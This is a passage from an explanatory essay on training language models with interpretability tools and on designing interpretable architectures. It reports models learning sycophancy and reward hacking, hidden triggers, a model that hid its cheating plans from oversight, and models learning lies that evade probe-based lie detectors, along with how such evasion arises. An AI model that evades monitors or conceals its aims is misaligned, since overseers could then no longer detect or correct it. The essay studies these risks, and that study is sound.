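Here π₀ is the response's probability before training, r is its reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the values on the right must be divided by their total to give probabilities.

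Suppose a model can give two equally good responses to a question, one of which flatters the user. Each starts with a probability of 50%. The grader likes flattery, so it gives the plain response a reward of 1 and the flattering one a reward of 2. With β at 1, the values for the two responses are proportional to e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39, and training moves the flattering response from 50% to 73%. To prevent this, the developer replaces the reward with

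r' = r − λs

where s is a flattery score, perhaps from a probe, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If s is 1 for the flattering response and 0 for the plain one, and λ is 1, both rewards become 1 and the flattering response returns to 50%. With λ at 2, it falls to 27%, so the same correction can make a model flatter less than it did originally. Raising β to 4 would also limit the increase, to 56%, but it would weaken every other lesson too.

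If s measures more than flattery, the correction can penalize other traits too. Suppose a friendly response and a curt one are equally honest and both have a reward of 1, but the probe gives the friendly response a flattery score of 0.4. After the subtraction, training lowers the probability of the friendly response from 50% to 40%. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats concepts as independent, though concepts often aren't.

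The general idea is called "explaining away" a concept. If something other than the model's lasting weights accounts for the flattery in the data, training is less likely to build flattery into the weights. A developer can do this by changing the reward, the activations, the prompt or the data. The equation describes an ideal result, so only experiments can show which of these methods works best.

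### Supplying the trait during training

The simplest version is inoculation prompting. The developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "flatter the user", and leaves the instruction out afterwards. Suppose 73% of the training responses are flattering. If the instruction already makes the model flatter users 73% of the time, training doesn't need to make it more flattering. Without the instruction, the model returns to its original rate of 50%.

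Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that inoculation prompting, which adds a single system prompt to the training data, reduced unwanted side effects of supervised fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues developed the method at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They point out that it is easier to use than methods that need a model's internals, since the developer changes only the prompt. Models that learn a narrow bad habit sometimes start to misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation prompting in a realistic setting to reduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%.

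Preventative steering has the same effect but uses a direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. They compute a persona vector as a difference of means, add it to the model's activations during fine-tuning, and stop adding it when training ends. The vector corresponds to the added 1 in the pirate example.

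An independent audit found that it worked only partially. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (stating false things as fact). Without steering, the models' scores for the trait rose from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy still scored 28% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 60% and 76% on two Qwen models. Hallucination fell even less, but the models' willingness to answer harmful requests changed dramatically:

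| Model | Hallucination score with the strongest steering | Attacks that succeeded without steering | Attacks that succeeded with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Much of this improvement probably came from undoing damage caused by the training data. When Llama was trained on the sycophancy data instead, attacks succeeded only 8% of the time, so the hallucination data seems to have weakened its refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and the results varied between safety tests. On Llama, the success rate of attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so these small changes may be due to chance, but the fall from 91.2% to 6.3% almost certainly isn't.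 Scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly moved in any of the runs, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would not have noticed that the models' safety had changed.

A different weakness of inoculation prompting is that the prompt has to bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tried it on a model that refused to write hate speech even when the prompt asked for it, and the model still learned hate speech from the training data. The method also didn't stop a model from learning a cipher it couldn't yet write. Preventative steering did well in two of three tests of this kind.

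Riché and colleagues propose using an adapter, a small set of removable weights, instead of a prompt or a direction. They first train it on separate data to show the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real task. At the end, they remove the first adapter. This worked in all three tests. A control adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about as little protection as no adapter, so the protection depends on what the adapter has learned.

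Their adapters also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompts did. A model trained with an inoculation prompt can still learn the unwanted trait but connect it with the prompt's wording. In their tests, prompts that contradicted the original, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring the misbehaviour back. The simplest type of adapter added no triggers that the researchers could find. An automated search for further triggers in models trained with it also found none, which they consider weak evidence that none exist. A more complicated adapter that preserved more of the desired behaviour did add some triggers.

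### Blocking or confining a concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. The developer finds the directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout training. The model then has to make its predictions without the concept, which wouldn't happen if the developer only removed the directions from the gradient. The method should work best when the model can fit the data another way. For example, a model can learn to give reckless advice about sports without becoming malicious in general. The method should work less well for pirate speech, because a model can't learn to predict pirate speech without learning the concept.

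Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine experiments on several families of models. In one, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over the nine experiments, the adapters gave the best balance between the wanted and unwanted traits, and a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated questions gave the worst. Concept ablation did worse than both inoculation prompting and preventative steering.

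The adapters' lead is uncertain, because the confidence intervals are wide and the researchers were testing their own method. They also tested preventative steering at only one strength, so it might do better with tuning. Still, the result counts against the idea that developers need interpretability to control training. Developers need examples of the unwanted trait to make either an adapter or a persona vector, but they can make an adapter without finding or interpreting anything inside the model.

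Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted concept, but in a part of the network that the developer can delete. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) mask the gradient of each training example to control which parts of the network the example can change. In the pirate example, a developer would let the pirate texts change only b and then set b to zero.

In one experiment, researchers masked gradients so that a language model with 303 million parameters could learn to predict the word "California" only through a single coordinate of the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) in layers 6 to 18. After training, that coordinate was also associated with related words such as Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had labelled only "California" for masking.

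Gradient routing could help when a developer can't label every document about a subject. Suppose a developer has found 300 of the 1,000 documents about a dangerous subject in a dataset. Data filtering removes those 300, but the model still learns from the other 700. With gradient routing, the 300 labelled documents may concentrate what the model learns about the subject in one part of the model, and what it learns from the other 700 may end up there too. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories had labels, gradient routing beat every other method they tried, including data filtering.

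When labels are complete, the researchers treat filtering as the standard to aim for, because a model can't learn from text it never sees. Gradient routing also took more planning than preventative steering, which can start from a finished model. The researchers had to choose the masks before training the model from scratch. Their largest model for this task had 700 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

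### Four methods on the same data

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of controlling what Llama 3.1 8B learned from the Dolci dataset: reward shaping (subtracting a concept's score from the reward), steering, inoculation prompting and data filtering. They first added traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence to 5% of the data. All four methods reduced the traits. Filtering, which here meant leaving out individual tokens, was less reliable for broad traits, probably because a formal tone doesn't depend on a few particular words.

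The researchers then tried to stop the model from learning to use bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines or dashes, targeting one habit at a time. This was a good test of the methods' precision because a text search can count each habit exactly, although for the same reason a developer who only wanted less bold text wouldn't need interpretability. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best and mostly preserved the model's accuracy. But almost everything that reduced one habit also reduced the others, much as the flattery probe penalised friendliness. Scores from SAE features were more selective but removed less of the target habit. The researchers suggest that the SAE had split each habit into several narrow features, such as one for bold text in a particular file format.

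Refusals were a more important test, because ordinary training on Dolci had made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. This held for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping could also make models safer than they were before preference training, as when λ is 2 in the flattery example, whereas filtering can only remove a lesson from the data. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of their results. The hate speech experiment suggests a possible reason, since a prompt that asks for harmful answers may have little effect on a model that already refuses to give them.

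The researchers first steered the model while it trained on the chosen responses, many of which complied with harmful requests. This failed because the refusal direction had less effect on the model after training than before, so training seemed to have compensated for the steering. Adding the refusal direction on the rejected responses instead worked better. The added direction already accounted for the refusals in these responses, so training put less pressure on the model to weaken its own tendency to refuse. Whether training counteracts steering can therefore depend on which responses the developer steers the model on.

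None of the methods worked well on the rare habits the team had found in Dolci, such as praising confused physics questions and inventing links. Even with the best method for each habit, the only statistically significant improvement was fewer invented links. Each habit combines several concepts and appears in few training examples. Increasing λ against sycophancy in general brought the model's sycophancy back to about its earlier level, and increasing it further mostly reduced accuracy. So far, interpretability has been much more useful for finding such habits than for preventing them.

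The success with refusals is the best evidence here that internal signals can improve training. But the equation for reward shaping works with any score s, including one from a second language model that reads each response. Bhalla and colleagues mainly took their scores from probes, steering directions and SAE features. Without a comparison with a language model's scores, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using the model's internals rather than from simply subtracting a score.

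### Probes as a source of reward

A probe can also supply the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes this way to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. Checking facts during reinforcement learning is expensive because a capable language model has to search the web for each claim. The researchers ran these checks on a limited set of answers and trained probes to predict the results.

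One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts the model, in a separate conversation, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction fixed the problem, and their estimates are the main part of the reward. Gemma also scores each reply for readability and relevance, so the model can't get a high reward by writing nonsense.

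Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations with the complete system. Out of every 100 false claims by the original model, the trained model avoids 10 without help. Placing retractions and corrections in the answer as the model writes it prevents another 35, partly because later sentences no longer build on the mistake. The model still makes the other 13 of the 58, but then corrects or retracts them.

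Using the new weights without the probes would reduce hallucinations by only 10%. The original model, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted into the text, already reduced them by roughly 31%. The full system also generates 32 possible corrections each time and uses the probes to choose among them. The system is useful for reducing hallucinations, but the headline figure greatly overstates how much training changed the model's own behavior.

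Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The probes also outperformed a cheap alternative, having Gemma grade its own corrections in words. Corrections selected from 256 candidates using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected using Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of a correction that Gemma did not express when asked.

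The researchers also checked whether the model had become evasive. Without inserted corrections, it made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, almost the same as the original model's 63.6. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although a test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so the evaluation could miss mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. The team checked examples by hand to reduce this risk.

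### Whether training on internals spoils them

The main objection to these methods is that a model may learn to defeat an internal signal instead of changing its behaviour. Olah and his co-authors saw this danger in 2019. Something similar has happened with written reasoning. The interviewer in The Cognitive Revolution recounts that OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat. The model cheated less at first, but later it cheated again without writing down its plans. Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

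If the same thing happened with activations, the model would still behave badly and the developer would have lost a way to detect it. Amodei's planned "MRI for AI" works as an independent check only if training hasn't taught models to pass it. Guess-and-check training has an advantage here because it doesn't train on the activations, so it puts no direct pressure on them to look harmless.

McGrath agrees that some versions of the technique are bound to fail. The worst is to calculate gradients through the probe, because these show how to change the activations to lower its score. The insurer's probe subtracted the second activation from twice the first, so an answer with activations of (3, 1) scored 5, above the threshold of 1.5. If training raised the second activation to 5, the score would fall to 1 and the probe would no longer flag the answer, even if it were just as wrong.

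Prasad and colleagues avoid this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the new model's output, so changes in the new model's activations can't directly distort the probes' results. To get a high reward without improving, the new model would have to find wording that misleads the copy, with only a score for each attempt to guide it. McGrath argues that correcting the mistake is easier.

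That seems to be what happened with hallucinations. After training, the probes chose successful corrections equally often whether they read the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. McGrath says in the interview that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probes. This is encouraging, but hallucination is an easy case because researchers can look up the facts. If a model learned to conceal its aims from a probe, they might have no similar way to detect it.

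Research by the non-profit FAR.AI shows that a model can still learn to evade a lie detector that reads a frozen copy of it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe to detect lies from the activations of the original model, rather than those of the model in training, and used it to help label data for further training. Some of the resulting models were honest, while others told lies that the probe missed. The outcome depended on how accurate the probe was, how much the training method let the model experiment, and how strongly it penalised changes from an honest original model.

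A small calculation shows why it matters how much a model can experiment during training. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 1, a lie that escapes detection earns 2, and a lie that the detector catches earns −1. If the detector catches half of all lies, the average lie earns 0.5, which is less than an honest answer. But if the model discovers one kind of lie that the detector always misses, that kind earns 2 every time. The model has many chances to discover such a lie in reinforcement learning, where it tries many answers, and far fewer when it trains on fixed pairs of responses. A more accurate detector leaves fewer such lies to discover. A strong penalty for change (a high β) reduces the benefit of discovering one, but it also holds back the improvements that the developer wants.

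FAR.AI's 2026 study, in which models learned to write code, came to a similar conclusion. Some models evaded the detector by changing their activations and others by changing what they wrote, but combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for change could prevent both. Together, the FAR.AI and Goodfire studies suggest that training on internal signals doesn't always teach evasion, but that using a frozen copy is not enough to make it safe. Both studies used fairly small models, and a more capable model might need fewer attempts to find a detector's blind spots.

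McGrath also proposes using some interpretability methods only for training and others only for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, because they must run on every example. Developers test a finished model much less often, so they could use slower methods, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate the model. In Goodfire's essay, McGrath concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which would make them less independent. If training moved a concept into a form that one tool couldn't detect, the others might miss it too.

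Even an independent test provides less assurance if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose every attempt produces a deceptive model and the test misses 10% of such models. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed. This problem affects any test used this way, whether or not it is based on the model's internals, and using interpretability in training doesn't remove it.

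Goodfire's leaders are more cautious about present uses than the essay's long-term vision might suggest. In the interview, McGrath says that nobody should yet use these techniques to train the most capable models. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, wouldn't recommend them for making a model less deceptive, and accepts that they may never be suitable for some purposes. Goodfire also sells monitoring, so training methods that made models harder to monitor would damage one of its own products. But it is withholding some details of its methods for commercial and safety reasons, which makes the methods harder for outsiders to test.

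Before anyone used intentional design on a leading model, McGrath would want serious auditing games to show that investigators could find faults in models trained with it at least as well as in models trained without it. That may be hard to show, because in AuditBench interpretability tools often gave investigators little help even with models that had not been trained against those tools. A fair test would have to start with faults that the tools reliably find in ordinary models. Otherwise, it couldn't show whether intentional design made the tools less effective.

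## Designing network architectures with interpretability

Inoculation prompts, steering and reward shaping don't change a network's architecture, which is the parts it has and how they connect. Some researchers change the architecture to make a network easier to understand. Others argue that understanding how existing networks work helps engineers design better ones. These two ideas need separate evidence, because a network can be easy to understand but perform poorly, and engineers often improve networks without knowing why their changes work.

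### Networks made mostly of zeros

A neuron in an ordinary language model has a weight for every coordinate of the residual stream, and almost none of these weights are zero, so tracing a computation through the weights means following thousands of connections at every step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

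To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else held at its average activation, and the researchers counted the circuit's nonzero weights. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python about equally well. They also passed a completeness test, because ablating a circuit badly damaged performance.

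The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit's parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check them all.

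Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1 and gets one closing bracket, while a nested list with two in 10 averages 0.2 and gets two. But if the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average falls to 0.1 and the model closes it with only one. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment can also make the model close a flat list with two, since two opening brackets in 12 tokens average 0.17.

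Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then got the model to make them. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Using the mechanism to predict failures on new inputs, just as someone could predict the car neuron's mistake about the house from its weights, is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuits.

They studied only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. On harder tasks, some parts of the circuits still mixed several concepts. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), explains a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

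A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

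They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations from one model to the other at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double quotation mark with a single one. The same procedure had a weaker effect on another task. If bridges worked on a large model, developers could keep using the efficient model and study a more readable sparse version, perhaps only for one important behaviour such as deception.

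### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that restricts the last stage of the computation and leaves most weights unrestricted. Before predicting a token, the model expresses its internal state as a combination of concepts. The developers used labels to teach it about 33,000 named concepts, and it finds about 100,000 more by itself. A residual term contains whatever the concepts don't capture. Each concept adds a fixed amount to a token's score for each unit of its activation, so the score is a sum of separate contributions.

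For example, the score for the token "fever" might be 2, with 1.2 from a named medical concept, 0.5 from a concept the model learned by itself, and 0.3 from the residual. If a developer sets the medical concept to zero, the score falls to exactly 0.8. In an ordinary model, attribution only estimates such effects.

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to tokens, and that removing the residual made only a small difference on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes concepts that the model learned by itself and that nobody named in advance. In the example, concepts account for 85% of the score for "fever", but the named concept accounts for only 60%. The sum also covers only what happens after the concepts are active. It doesn't explain how the text was identified as medical in the layers below, where most of the model's computation takes place.

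Steerling's average score on seven benchmarks was higher than those of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, although it was trained with less compute. Guide Labs says it performs within range of models trained with up to ten times as much compute. But both Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B date from 2023, and developers have since found better data and training methods, which could hide a loss in performance from using concepts. An ordinary model trained on the same 1.35 trillion tokens would be a fairer comparison.

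Guide Labs also says that developers can control the model by editing concepts instead of using thousands of safety training examples. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this independently and found no sign of such control. The researchers gave Steerling descriptions of patients and asked it to flag those who needed urgent care. Of 132 urgent cases written by doctors, it flagged 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of emergency. The best setting corrected 17 misses but lost 25 correct flags. Suppressing random concepts instead corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct flags.

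The test is limited evidence against Steerling's concepts, because Steerling could hardly do the task even without edits. Over all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the urgent ones and 30% of the harmless ones. If a model flagged a random 36% of cases on each run, a second run would correct about 36% of the first run's misses and lose about 64% of its correct flags. Suppressing random concepts in Steerling corrected 31% and lost 62%, so the edits may only have replaced one set of guesses with another. Guide Labs released Steerling after pretraining only, which may be why it did badly. A fair test of the concepts would use a task that the model can do.

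Basu and colleagues had more success steering an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a difference-of-means direction. At the highest steering strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 correct flags. They calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on, which inflates the result.

### Why models attend to the first token

Most design choices are based little on theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that people still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error". Attention sinks are a good test of whether interpretability has changed this, because researchers described them, explained them, and then saw related changes in widely used models.

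At each position in a text, an attention head scores the tokens so far and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It outputs the weighted average of the information at those tokens, called their values. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) gave the name "attention sink" to a pattern in which many heads put most of their attention on the first token, even when it carries no useful information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other common models.

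The usual explanation is that a head must always attend to something. If four irrelevant tokens each score 0, each gets a weight of 25%, and the head adds a mixture of them to the residual stream. If the first token scores 5 instead, it gets 98% of the weight, since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1 for each of the other three. Training also makes the first token's value vector very small, so the head's output is close to zero.

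Researchers tested this explanation by removing the rule that attention weights must add up to one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that lacked this rule. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on a task where a head should act only when a trigger appears, standard attention must form a sink to succeed. A head without the rule learned the same task and formed no sink.

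Sinks also seem to be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks prevent information from different tokens from blending too much as it passes through many layers. The need for a sink appears to be general, but the mechanism varies between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting components and showed that disrupting any one of them weakened, moved or removed it. Other models form sinks despite lacking one or another of these components.

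### From the explanation to new designs

If attention heads need a place to put excess attention, a designer can provide one. "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" (2023) trained a 160-million-parameter model with a special token for this purpose at the start of every text. The model learned about as well as an ordinary one. To stay stable on a long stream of text, it needed to keep only the special token from the start of the text in memory, while the ordinary model needed to keep several opening tokens.

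Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, credits a simpler version to Miller, who proposed in 2023 adding 1 to the total that the weights are divided by. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss replaces the 1 with a number that each attention head learns. If that number is e⁵ and four irrelevant tokens each score 0, the tokens together receive less than 3% of the attention, and the rest is not assigned to any token.

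The measured gains from this learned sink are small. Wang trained otherwise identical models with and without it, three times at each size. The sink reduced the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters, 0.0052 at 124 million and 0.0103 at 350 million, though the last reduction had a standard error of 0.0084 and could be chance. A reduction of 0.01 means roughly 1% lower perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that MiniMax tried a learned sink and dropped it. Some heads still used the first token, and the company decided the extra complexity wasn't worthwhile.

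A gate has worked better. It multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token, so the head can output almost nothing whichever tokens it attends to. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) compared more than 30 variants. These are some of the results for versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, each trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

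| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| More attention heads | 5.953 | 58.5% | not reported |
| Separate gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 60.8% | 4.8% |
| One gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.1% | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 59.2% | 29.7% |

The extra attention heads add as many parameters as the separate gates, so the gates' advantage doesn't come from size. Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate (the size of each training step), one ordinary model failed to train, while the gated version improved. After the models were extended to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a test of long texts at that length and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal. Gates lowered perplexity much less in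 a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, from 6.18 to 6.13.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to a gate making the head's calculation more flexible and often being nearly closed, which filters out information that the current token doesn't need. Removing the attention sink doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the gate on the values achieved over three quarters of the best gate's reduction in perplexity while still leaving about 30% of attention on the first token.

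The learned sink came from an explanation of what heads were doing, while the successful gate came mostly from trial and error. Qiu and colleagues took gates that engineers already used in other designs, tried them in five places, and measured attention sinks to help explain why the best one worked. The distinction isn't exact, because they cite a 2023 paper that had already used gates to help heads "do nothing". The gates in that paper were meant to remove extreme activations, which make models harder to compress.

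Developers have since adopted the gate. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 has it in the quarter of its layers that use full attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that another form of gating lowered the loss by 0.026 after 276 billion training tokens and kept gradients steadier.

Gates may also make models slightly easier to interpret. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gates suppress extreme activations, which makes it easier for a linear probe to predict the next token. Similarly, the changes that made the last layer of Cammarata's image model interpretable were meant only to help deep networks learn. Making a model easier to interpret therefore doesn't always make it less capable, although weight-sparse models do lose a great deal of capability.

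### Testing a claim about a design

To show that a design makes models easier to understand, researchers should train an ordinary model on the same data with the same compute, then compare the two models' abilities and how well people understand each. Gao and colleagues instead compared models of equal ability. This is a fair test of whether a network can do the same job with simpler circuits, but it does not account for the very large difference in compute.

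Researchers should also measure understanding by something that training did not directly improve. Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its nonzero weights, and their training method removed nonzero weights, so some of the 16-fold reduction came directly from the method. Predicting a model's mistakes on long lists is a better measure. Researchers could spend a day with each model and then predict its answers to 100 new prompts. Suppose they get 90 right for the sparse model and 70 for the ordinary one. If people who have seen only the models' past answers get 88 and 69, the sparse model is mainly more predictable, and looking inside it added only two correct predictions.

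Qiu and colleagues showed that gates work, with good controls for size and data, but their experiments provide little evidence about how best to find such designs. To test whether interpretability leads to better designs, two teams with equal budgets could look for an improvement, one with the explanation of attention sinks and one without, and count the training runs each needed. Nobody seems to have tried this.

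It would take less work to write down what an explanation predicts before training the new model. If gates on the values help only because heads can't attend to nothing, the gates shouldn't help a model that already has a learned sink. In Wang's smallest models, this was true of one kind of gate, but another still reduced the loss by 0.0036. At 350 million parameters, the two kinds reduced it by 0.0084 and 0.0089 when added to a model with a learned sink. Wang's explanation is that superposition mixes irrelevant features into the values and a gate filters them out. Gates did protect the models when Wang added artificial interference, which shows that they can filter noise, but not that the noise in an ordinary model comes from superposition.
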